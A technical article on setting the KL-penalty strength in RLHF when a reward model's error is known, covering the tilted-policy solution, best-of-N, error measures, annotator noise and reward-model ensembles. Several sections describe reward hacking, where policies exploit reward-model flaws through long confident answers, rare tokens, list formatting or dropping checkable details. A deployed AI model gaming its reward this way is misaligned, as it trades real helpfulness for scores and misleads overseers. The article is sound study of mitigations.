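# Choosing the strength of KL regularisation when the reward model's error is known

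## What does the KL penalty control?

KL regularisation limits how far a language model moves from its starting point while it is trained to score higher on some measure of quality. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Then they collect human preferences, usually judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and fit a second model to them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, rate each one with the second model, and adjust the language model to make highly rated responses more likely.

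That second model is the *reward model*, and its score for a response is the proxy reward, r̂. The designer cares about the true reward r, the actual quality of the response, which nobody observes directly. The difference between the two on a given response, e = r̂ − r, is the reward error. In experiments, researchers often use a much larger "gold" reward model in place of r so that they can measure this error. A reward model fitted to a limited number of human judgements always has some error, and training can raise r̂ by raising r or by raising e.

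The language model itself is a *policy*: for each prompt, a probability distribution over possible responses. The starting model is the reference policy π0, and the model under training is π. The usual measure of how far π has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[ log π(y) − log π0(y) ],

where E_π is the average over responses y that π itself produces. It is the expected log-ratio of the two probabilities, and natural logarithms make its unit the nat. KL is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. To estimate it, as Lambert explains, engineers sample from the model under training, compute each sample's log-probability under both models, and average the differences. A policy that always gives one particular response, which π0 gave with probability p, lies log(1/p) nats from π0. Because the average runs over π's own outputs, the cost falls on responses that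 π0 would seldom have given. It can fall lightly, though: raising a one-in-a-million response to one in a hundred costs only about 0.08 nats.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

KL-regularised training looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π0).

The penalty coefficient β sets how much proxy reward the policy must gain per additional nat of KL divergence to offset the penalty, so a larger β is a stronger constraint. Some papers put 1/β in front of the KL term instead, which makes a larger β a weaker constraint. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF, present in most implementations as of 2026, although Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists recent recipes for tool-using agents that omit it.

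The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Fix a prompt, and define

π_β(y) = π0(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β),

where the sum Z runs over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r̂(y) = β·log(π_β(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z. Now average both sides over an arbitrary policy π and subtract β·KL(π‖π0). The log π0 terms cancel, which leaves

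J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_β. So π_β is the unique maximiser, and the maximum value is β·log Z. This optimum, the *tilted policy*, is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r̂/β) and then renormalised. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, points out that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, that control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

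The last formula also covers policies that miss the optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that any policy π falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy π_β. Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to moving the model towards π_β. How close it gets depends on the optimiser, the number of steps and the capacity of the network.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and proxy rewards (0, 1, 2). At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, e and e². Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing each product by their sum gives the second row below.

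| β | Probabilities of the three responses | Mean proxy reward | KL from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| near 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

A large β keeps the policy close to the reference π0, while a small β concentrates it on the responses the reward model rates highest. Whatever the value of β, the policy can't give a response that has zero probability under π0, because β only changes the factor that multiplies each of π0's probabilities.

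### Penalty, budget and best-of-N

A designer can also set the distance directly by maximising E_π[r̂] subject to KL(π‖π0) ≤ K, where K is the KL budget. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, presents both the penalised and the budgeted problem. The solution to the budgeted problem is also a tilted policy, with β replaced by a Lagrange multiplier that makes the policy's KL equal K. In the example, a budget of 0.32 nats and a penalty of β = 1 select the same policy. As β falls from infinity to zero, the tilted policies cover every KL from zero to a maximum, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the resulting curve as the best possible trade-off between reward and KL.

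Beyond the maximum (1.61 nats in the example), the budget no longer binds and the matching β is zero. Mroueh's budget is also an average over prompts. A single β satisfies it by letting the policy move further on prompts where the proxy rewards differ widely between responses, and less where they hardly differ. Capping each prompt separately would require a different β for each.

*Best-of-N*, the other common way of optimising against a reward model, involves no training. It draws N responses from π0 and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Increasing N, like decreasing β, allows a larger KL from π0. For years papers gave the KL of this procedure as log N − (N−1)/N, which is about 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample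 is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, the policy approaches always choosing the better output, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

According to the same paper, the formula is accurate when every response is very unlikely under π0. If no response has a probability above p, the formula overshoots by at most 2N(N−1)p. For paragraph-length answers, p is usually tiny. If p is one in a billion and N is 1,000, the overshoot is at most 0.002 nats. For yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, the formula can be badly wrong.

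Best-of-N does not produce exactly a tilted policy either. In the three-response example, best-of-4 gives probabilities of about (0.06, 0.35, 0.59), with a KL divergence of 0.56 nats and a mean proxy reward of 1.53. The tilted policy with the same KL divergence, at β of about 0.72, has a slightly higher mean proxy reward of 1.55. For bounded rewards, Mroueh proves that the divergence between best-of-N and the tilted policy with a KL budget of log N is at most a factor divided by √N. But that factor grows exponentially in 1/β, so the bound is of little use when optimisation is strong.

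A variant called soft best-of-N picks among the N candidates at random, with weights exp(r̂/β), instead of always keeping the top one. It becomes ordinary best-of-N as β goes to zero and plain sampling from π0 as β becomes large (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*). As N grows with β fixed, it approaches the tilted policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the remaining divergence by sinh²(1/(2β))/N when the rewards span a range of one. At β = 1 the numerator is 0.27, so a handful of samples is enough. At β = 0.1 it is about 5,500, and the bound only becomes useful with many thousands of samples.

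The equivalence is loosest for reinforcement learning in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-N with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, run mostly without a KL penalty. They found that PPO used far more KL for the same improvement. A policy can change in ways that add to the KL without affecting either r̂ or r. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation across methods, although it behaves consistently within one. When they plotted true reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. So a budget K found to be safe for best-of-N does not carry over to a training run, and the theory based on the tilted policy describes an ideal optimiser that PPO only approximates.

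### β as a price, and the units it comes in

Let V(K) be the highest mean proxy reward that any policy can reach within K nats of the reference. Take the tilted policy for some β and call its divergence K_β. Since it maximises E_π[r̂] − β·KL, no policy at another distance K can do better on that objective, and therefore

V(K) ≤ V(K_β) + β·(K − K_β).

The right-hand side is a straight line of slope β that touches the curve V at K_β and lies on or above it everywhere else. Hence β is the slope of V at K_β, the rate at which proxy reward increases per additional nat of KL divergence. Dymetman derives the underlying relation using convex duality, the general theory of such touching lines.

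The table confirms this, with each further nat bringing less proxy reward. Going from the reference to β = 1 gains 0.65 units of proxy reward for 0.32 nats, an average of 2.0 per nat. From β = 1 to β = 0.5 the average gain is 0.70 per nat, which lies between the slopes at those two points, as expected. From β = 0.5 to β = 0 it is 0.34 per nat.

One special case gives the whole curve. If proxy rewards under π0 follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilted policy sits at K = σ²/(2β²) and gains σ²/β, so that

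V(K) − V(0) = σ√(2K) and β = σ/√(2K).

Mroueh shows that, whatever the algorithm, the gain is at most σ√(2K) for any reward whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In general, the formulas are approximately correct near the reference. In the three-response example, where σ is 0.78, they give 0.31 nats at β = 1, and the actual value is 0.32. At β = 0.5 they give 1.22 nats, which is above the actual 0.92 because no reward exceeds 2.

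The tilted policy depends on r̂ and β only through the ratio r̂/β. Doubling every proxy reward therefore has the same effect as halving β, and doubling both the rewards and β leaves the policy unchanged. This means that a statement such as "β = 0.1 is a weak penalty" is meaningful only if the scale of the reward is specified. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect at any β, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z.

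The scale of a learned reward is partly an artifact of training, and Gao and colleagues had to correct for this before comparing reward models. Their training labels always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, even when the difference was slight, which left the proxy scores miscalibrated. They shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy's mean score was zero, rescaled the gold scores to unit variance, and rescaled the proxy scores to best predict labels that did record the degree of preference.

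β is an amount of reward per nat, so a rule such as "β equals twice the typical error" at least makes sense when the error is measured in units of reward. K is a number of nats, so a rule for K has to compare the error with another quantity in units of reward, such as the spread of true reward among the reference policy's responses.

### More proxy reward, less true reward

The results so far don't involve the true reward, r. The tilted policy is the best policy for the reward model's scores, and a smaller β always raises the expected score. As β shrinks, true reward usually rises at first too, because a reward model with any merit ranks most responses in roughly the right order. It then levels off and, in many experiments, falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern for reward models of various sizes. *Overoptimisation* is the range in which more proxy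 reward brings less true reward; Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define it in nearly these words in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Aminian and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any case in which the reward model has some error, which would include every real training run.

In overoptimisation, the policy gets better at earning r̂ on new prompts as well as old ones, but r̂ is the wrong target. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. Lambert gives two typical results of overoptimisation: long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and repetition of rare tokens (fragments of text) that raise the score because of quirks in the reward model's training.

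In the three-response example, suppose the true rewards are (0, 1, 0.5), so that the reward model is right about the first two responses and overrates the third by 1.5. The mean true reward is 0.40 under the reference policy. As β decreases, it rises to a peak of about 0.57 near β = 0.7 (about 0.6 nats from the reference), then falls to 0.50 as β approaches zero. Someone who knew the true rewards would choose β = 0.7 if restricted to tilted policies, but without that restriction they would not need the reward model.

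A designer may realistically know only the size of the error, as a single figure, perhaps from checking the reward model against careful human ratings on a sample of the reference policy's responses. The designer then has to choose β or K based on that figure. Aouad and colleagues study a closely related problem, using the number of human comparisons instead of the size of the error. In their idealised model, the budget should grow only with the logarithm of that number.

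The size of the reward model's error does not by itself determine how strong the penalty should be. In the example, the root-mean-square error under the reference policy (the square root of the average of e²) is 0.67. If the reward model instead underrated the third response by 1.5, the true rewards would be (0, 1, 3.5) and the root-mean-square error would still be 0.67. But true reward would then keep rising as β falls to zero, so any penalty would reduce it.

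## What does it mean to know a reward model's error?

A designer can summarise a reward model's error in several ways, and one summary does not determine another. The two versions of the three-response example have the same root-mean-square error, 0.67, but differ on other measures. When the model overrates the third response, the correlation between r̂ and r under π0 is 0.65, and the model correctly ranks 81% of pairs of different responses drawn from π0. When it underrates the third response, the correlation is 0.97 and it ranks all such pairs correctly.

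### Bounds, averages and correlations

The strongest knowledge would be a bound c on the error of every response, so that |e(y)| ≤ c for all y. Any policy's mean proxy reward would then lie within c of its mean true reward. A policy whose mean proxy reward was more than 2c above π0's would therefore also have a higher mean true reward than π0, however far it had moved. In the example, c is 1.5, so the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 3 to guarantee an improvement, but it can rise by at most 1.3. Sampling can't establish such a bound, because the largest error may be on a response that nobody has sampled. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject the bound as a description of real reward functions, because in many realistic cases these differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

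Theorists more often assume a small mean squared error under the reference policy, ε² = E_π0[e²]. A response with probability p can then have an error as large as ε/√p, so this assumption limits the error on common responses but hardly restricts it on rare ones. The mean squared error also includes any constant offset in a prompt's rewards, which doesn't matter because it cancels out of the tilted policy. Comparisons determine a reward model only up to such a constant for each prompt, so it makes sense to subtract each prompt's mean error before using ε. In the example, subtracting the mean error of 0.3 lowers the root-mean-square error from 0.67 to 0.60.

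Multiplying r̂ by a positive constant changes its squared error but not which response best-of-N selects. Sriraman and Block (2026) object to squared error for this reason in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. The objection is weaker for KL-regularised training, because the scale of r̂ affects the resulting policy when β is fixed.

The correlation ρ between r̂ and r is unitless and carries the same information as their squared error with offset and scale removed. If both rewards are rescaled to mean zero and variance one, the mean squared difference between them is 2(1 − ρ). Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy, which for a language model is π0. They found this correlation in four settings (traffic control, pandemic response, blood-glucose regulation and RLHF),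 but optimising the proxy broke it and left true reward below its level under the base policy. They also derive the strength of a chi-squared penalty from ρ.

Some stopping rules take as input the angle between two reward functions. To define this angle, we treat each reward function as a vector with one coordinate per response and subtract its mean. If we weight the coordinates by π0, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is exactly ρ. Other weights give a different angle. In the example with the overrated response, the angle is 50 degrees when π0 supplies the weights and 60 degrees when all three responses count equally. Anyone who reports an angle therefore needs to state the weights, just as anyone who reports an average error needs to state the distribution.

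All these averages can look excellent even when the reward model makes a serious mistake. Suppose r has a standard deviation of one, and r̂ equals r except on a single response, which π0 gives once in a million draws and r̂ overrates by 100. The root-mean-square error is 0.1, the correlation is about 0.995, and the model ranks practically every pair correctly. Yet raising that response's probability to one in a hundred increases the mean proxy reward by 1.0, with a KL divergence from π0 of only 0.08 nats. If proxy rewards were normally distributed, a policy could gain at most about 0.4 at the same KL divergence.

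### Pairwise accuracy and its conversion to a correlation

In practice, the number a designer has is usually *accuracy*, the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. When r̂ and r are jointly normal, accuracy and correlation determine each other. Draw two responses independently from π0 and take the difference in true reward and the difference in proxy reward. These differences are also jointly normal, with the same correlation ρ. After rescaling, they can be written as

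Δr = X and Δr̂ = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z,

where X and Z are independent standard normal variables. The point (X, Z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The line where Δr changes sign and the line where Δr̂ changes sign cross at the angle θ = arccos(ρ). The two differences have opposite signs in two opposite wedges of angle θ, which together cover a fraction θ/π of all directions. Hence

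accuracy = 1 − θ/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Statisticians write the same relation in terms of Kendall's tau (τ), the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. *The Nonparanormal SKEPTIC* (2012) gives it as ρ = sin(πτ/2). There it applies more widely, to any pair of variables that becomes jointly normal after a separate increasing transformation of each, and ρ is the correlation after the transformations.

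The fourth column below adds the assumption that the error is independent of r, and the last column shows the accuracy a designer would measure if a random 25% of the labels were wrong.

| Accuracy | Correlation ρ | Angle | Spread of error ÷ spread of true reward | Accuracy against labels with 25% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 72° | 3.1 | 55% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 54° | 1.4 | 60% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 45° | 1.0 | 62.5% |
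| 80% | 0.81 | 36° | 0.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 18° | 0.3 | 70% |

An accuracy of 75% thus corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.71, with an error that varies as much as the true reward. The conversion depends on the assumption of normality. In the example with the overrated response, it gives an accuracy of 72% for a correlation of 0.65, but the actual accuracy is 81%.

Accuracy depends only on how the reward model orders responses. If the proxy reward of the third response rose from 2 to 20, every ranking would stay the same, but at β = 1 the tilted policy would give that response almost every time instead of 53% of the time. Sriraman and Block show that a reward model can have no ranking errors and an arbitrarily large squared error. Conversely, a reward model with a small squared error can misrank many responses when their true rewards are very close together. They prove that few ranking errors are enough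 for well-tuned best-of-N to achieve an optimal win rate (the share of comparisons its responses win), but not enough to guarantee a high mean true reward. They prefer the win rate as a goal because annotators who only compare responses may give no evidence that a numerical true reward exists. β is expressed in units of reward per unit of KL divergence, so a designer who accepts that argument has no scale of true reward on which to set it.

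A reward model's accuracy also doesn't determine how spread out its scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. The time needed for a fixed gain in reward grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3. In their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with a larger variance sometimes worked better than training on the ground-truth reward. They also warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead, because benchmarks contain other models' responses while training uses the policy's own.

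A reward model's measured error also depends on how ties are counted. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) splits accuracy into discriminative ability, which concerns pairs whose true quality differs, and specificity, the share of truly equal pairs that receive equal scores. A reward model with continuous scores almost never gives two responses the same score. If a fifth of all pairs are truly equal, such a model can't exceed 80% accuracy by this definition, even if it ranks every other pair correctly. Many benchmarks leave out ties, so they don't measure the score differences between equally good responses, even though a policy will be trained on those differences.

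### The weight of the tails

The tails of the error describe how quickly large errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition: a distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^{tx}·Pr(error > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Error is heavy-tailed when the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed when it falls at least as fast as some exponential. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, and a distribution whose tail falls as a power of x is heavy-tailed. Any real reward model has finitely many possible inputs and so has a largest error. Kwa and colleagues therefore call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well.

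We can infer little about a reward model's largest errors from its average error. If the root-mean-square error is 1, up to 1% of responses could have errors of 10 or more. Under a normal distribution with the same root-mean-square error, fewer than one response in 10²² would be overrated that much. The difference matters because a KL penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues prove. Even if we know that the error is light-tailed, we still don't know its typical size or how it relates to the true reward. For example, a reward model could overrate every long answer by the same moderate amount and still have light-tailed error.

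Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked approximately normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. They then searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.2, against a baseline of 0.3, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

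This is reasonable evidence that those two models' scores are light-tailed, but weaker evidence that their errors are. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual, but possible, for heavy-tailed error and heavy-tailed true reward to combine into a light-tailed score. Sampling can also miss rare responses, since 16,000 draws would have only a 1.6% chance of including the one-in-a-million response described above.

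### How annotators' disagreement distorts the figure

The conversion from accuracy to correlation assumes that the comparisons are free of noise. Human comparisons are not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between annotators at 60–75%. Suppose each label is wrong with probability q, independently of everything else. A reward model with true accuracy a then matches the labels with probability

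q + (1 − 2q)·a,

because it agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. At q = 0.25, a perfect reward model scores 75%.

Two annotators disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q) rather than q. An agreement rate of 75% therefore implies that about 15% of labels are wrong, and a rate of 60% implies about 28%. Because of these errors, the same measured accuracy can correspond to a mediocre reward model or a nearly perfect one. For example, a reward model that matches 70% of held-out labels has ρ ≈ 0.59 if every label is assumed correct. Correcting for label errors gives ρ ≈ 0.78 if annotators agree 75% of the time and ρ ≈ 0.99 if they agree 60% of the time.

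In the Bradley–Terry model, however, which most reward-model training assumes, the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ is 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))), so labels are least reliable when two responses are almost equally good. The reward model also makes most of its mistakes on such pairs. The label and the reward model are therefore wrong about the same pair, and so agree, more often than if mistakes were spread evenly over pairs. As a result, the correction overstates the model's accuracy for a given average rate of wrong labels.

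In the Bradley–Terry model, the unit of reward also depends on how consistent annotators are. A difference of one unit means that 73% of labels favour the better response. If annotators are less consistent, the same difference in quality produces a smaller difference in r̂, so a fixed β constrains the policy more strongly.

None of this helps if annotators agree on a mistake. If they all prefer confident answers to correct ones, agreement is high, the inferred q is low, and a reward model that has learned the same preference has high held-out accuracy. Held-out accuracy measures how well the model predicts annotators' choices, so it reflects accuracy about r only to the extent that annotators judge r correctly.

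### Random and systematic error

Averaging separates the errors that more data would remove from those it would leave. Imagine building the reward model many times, each time with new comparisons, new labels from the same pool of annotators, and a new random seed. Let r̄(y) be the average score that response y receives across these reward models. The error of any one of them is

e(y) = [r̂(y) − r̄(y)] + [r̄(y) − r(y)].

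The difference r̂ − r̄, which averages to zero over the repetitions, is *random error*. The difference r̄ − r, which is the same every time, is *systematic error*. Random error contributes the variance to the mean squared error, and systematic error contributes the squared bias.

A policy trains against one particular reward model, though, so the average of e over responses matters more for the policy. If the error is random, its average over a recognisable group of responses, such as those with bulleted lists, approaches zero as the group grows. If the error is systematic, the average stays away from zero, and the policy can gain proxy reward by producing more responses of that kind. The same error can be random with respect to labels and systematic for the policy. For example, if the training data happen to contain only a few comparisons with bulleted lists, and the lists happen to win,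 the reward model may overrate all lists. New data would remove this error, but a policy trained against this reward model can still exploit it.

Label noise is the clearest source of random error. If annotators make mistakes independently, the mistakes average out as labels accumulate. Having few comparisons also produces random error, as with the lists, and more comparisons reduce it for the kinds of response they cover. Comparisons drawn from π0 rarely include responses that are uncommon for π0, so adding more of them only slowly improves the reward model on those responses, which optimisation may lead the policy to produce. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) treats this mismatch between the policy's responses and the training data as a separate factor. This factor multiplies the error measured on the training distribution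 and grows with the policy's chi-squared divergence from that distribution.

A reward model that cannot express the true reward has systematic error. Even with unlimited data, it converges only to the best approximation within its class, and the remaining error depends on features of the response. Researchers who use a large gold reward model and small proxies are trying to imitate this, since a network of finite size may not fully capture human preferences. Annotators' shared biases also cause systematic error. Collecting ten times as many labels from people who favour long answers will only establish that preference more precisely. Experiments with a gold reward model leave out this source of error because they treat the gold model's judgement as the truth.

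### Estimating the error

Held-out labels are the easiest evidence to obtain. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so sampling noise is small compared with the uncertainty about wrong labels. Mean squared error is harder to measure. Tang and colleagues point out that it typically can't be observed from pairwise preferences, because it depends on the value of r for each response. A designer would need numerical ratings or a gold model.

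Repeated annotation gives an estimate of q, and taking the majority label reduces it. If each label is independently wrong 25% of the time, the majority of five labels is wrong about 10% of the time. A reward model's accuracy against these majorities is closer to its accuracy against r than its accuracy against single labels is, provided the annotators' mistakes are independent.

An *ensemble* provides an error estimate for each response and requires no new labels. Developers train several reward models that differ in some random factor, score a response with all of them, and use the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty. Two groups tested this approach at almost the same time, with the small models then in use.

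Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same 46,000 prompts, changing only the random seed. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences, and in one version they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate noise in human labels. They compared three ways of combining scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold reward over the average single reward model by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. Taking the minimum or subtracting the variance prevented overoptimisation, but using the mean still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy.

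With PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of β = 0.01. With a single reward model trained on noisy labels, eliminating it required β = 0.2 and considerably reduced performance. The ensemble's spread also behaved like a measure of error. It started much higher with noisy labels, and it grew by about 2.5 times when the policy optimised the mean but only by about 20% when the objective also penalised variance.

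Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and varied more of the process. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size it was 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations below one point. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. The models' rankings also diverged further as RLHF proceeded, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

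Combining reward models in groups of five improved the choice of summaries, as measured by a larger reward model. By that measure, summaries chosen by the average single reward model beat the reference policy's 85.3% of the time. The figure rose to 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% for ensembles whose members also differed in pretraining. But all members shared some errors. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50%, compared with 8% among both preferred and rejected responses in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped their numbers, so they contained fewer details that could be wrong.

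Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, while Coste and colleagues were more positive. The difference in their labels probably explains part of the disagreement. Coste and colleagues reversed some of a gold model's labels at random, which adds noise but no shared bias towards lists or length, so their ensembles had an easier kind of error to correct.

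A little algebra shows the limit. Write the score from member m as

r̂_m = r + b + v_m,

where b is the error that all members share and v_m is the member's own. Differences between members contain only the v_m, because b cancels. Suppose b and v_m are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Every member then has a root-mean-square error of 0.71, but the spread between members suggests 0.5. Averaging five members reduces the real error to 0.55, while their spread suggests that the average is off by only 0.22. With more members, the apparent error goes to zero and the real one to 0.5.

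Disagreement therefore measures only the variance that comes from what differs between members. If all members learn from the same labels, as in both experiments, b includes any effect that the wrong labels have on every member. If they start from the same pretrained model, b includes that model's peculiarities. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimisation moves the policy towards such regions.

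Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs whose members share one network and differ only in a final layer or in small trainable add-ons, and others that average the parameters of several reward models into one. It also notes that some of this work stresses the need for diverse reward signals. Members that share a network also share more of their error, so a small spread in their scores is weaker evidence that the reward model is right.

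## Does random error call for a stronger constraint?

If the reward model's error is independent of the true reward, a larger β only lowers the true reward, so this kind of error does not call for a stronger constraint. For the clearest case, suppose that under π0 the true rewards of the responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ_r, and that the reward model adds to each an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ_e.

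### The case of independent error

The tilted policy multiplies π0 by exp(r̂/β). Since r̂ = r + e, this multiplier splits in two:

exp(r̂/β) = exp(r/β)·exp(e/β).

Because r and e are independent under π0, the first factor changes only the distribution of r, and the second changes only the distribution of e. Multiplying a normal density by exp(x/β) raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. Relative to π0, the tilted policy therefore gains

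- σ_r²/β in true reward,
- σ_e²/β in error, and
- (σ_r² + σ_e²)/β in proxy reward.

The gain in true reward doesn't depend on σ_e. At a given β, a policy trained on the noisy score achieves as much true reward as one trained on r itself, and it achieves more as β falls. The splitting argument holds without normality as long as exp(e/β) has a finite average under π0. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the error is independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward the policy achieves grows without bound as β approaches zero.

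The cost of the noise appears in the KL divergence, which is

K = σ_r²/(2β²) + σ_e²/(2β²).

The second term is the distance the policy travels towards responses with lucky errors. If the designer fixes the budget K instead of β, the gain in true reward is

ρ·σ_r·√(2K), with ρ = σ_r/√(σ_r² + σ_e²),

where ρ is again the correlation between r̂ and r. By the limit that Mroueh proved, no policy within K nats can gain more than σ_r√(2K), so independent noise costs a fraction 1 − ρ of the best possible gain.

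When σ_r = σ_e = 1, a budget of 2 nats raises proxy reward by 2.8 and true reward by 1.4. A budget of 8 nats raises them by 5.7 and 2.8, and a perfect reward model would achieve the same gain in true reward with 4 nats. Between 2 and 8 nats, the gap between proxy and true reward doubles from 1.4 to 2.8, but so does the gain in true reward. A widening gap therefore doesn't show that true reward is falling. To find out whether it is, a designer has to measure true reward, or a gold model's estimate of it, at several distances from π0.

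Gao and colleagues derive the same relation for individual responses. Among responses whose proxy reward is x above average, the mean true reward is above average by

x·σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ_e²).

This ratio, the *reliability* of the score, equals ρ². If independent normal noise were the only problem, true reward would always rise with proxy reward. In their experiments true reward eventually fell, so they inferred that the noise had a different distribution or that something else was also going wrong. They mainly suspected the second explanation, that reward models fail on responses unlike their training data.

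Best-of-N also selects on r̂ alone, so the same ratio applies to it. The expected maximum of N standard normal draws is a little below √(2 log N), and is 3.24 for N = 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result to analyse best-of-N. With equal variances, best-of-1,000 raises proxy reward by 4.6 and true reward by 2.3, and best-of-10,000 raises them by 5.4 and 2.7.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that training on a proxy falls further short of the ideal as the reward error grows and the penalty weakens, and suggests that this explains reward hacking. But true reward can still rise while the shortfall grows. In the normal case, the shortfall at a KL budget K is (1 − ρ)·σ_r·√(2K), which increases with K, as does the gain. The paper also proves that ensembles help, and we can use the formula to estimate how much. Averaging five reward models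 with independent errors, each as variable as the true reward, raises ρ from 0.71 to 0.91 and the true gain at 8 nats from 2.8 to 3.7. At a fixed β, averaging would leave the true gain unchanged and reduce the KL.

### When random error does lower true reward

An error can average zero for every kind of response and still depend on quality, because its size may vary with quality. Suppose 90% of the reference policy's responses are sound, with a true reward of 1, and 10% are confused, with a true reward of 0. The reward model's errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for sound responses and 1.5 for confused ones, perhaps because the training data contained few confused responses.

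The multiplier exp(e/β) averages exp(s²/(2β²)) over a group with normal errors of standard deviation s, so the tilted policy favours the group with the more variable errors. In this example, tilting multiplies the odds of a confused response by exp(1/β² − 1/β). The share of confused responses falls from 10% under π0 to a minimum of 8% at β = 2. It returns to 10% at β = 1 and reaches 45% at β = 0.5, where mean true reward is 0.55, down from 0.90 under π0. Random error therefore does call for a constraint here, and the best β is 2.

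If the designer knows s for each group, a better remedy is to subtract s²/(2β) from the score. This cancels the advantage exactly, so β can be as small as the designer likes. It is the mean-minus-variance rule that Coste and colleagues tried with ensembles, with the variance multiplied by 1/(2β). With an ensemble, the rule works only to the extent that the ensemble's spread reflects the real error.

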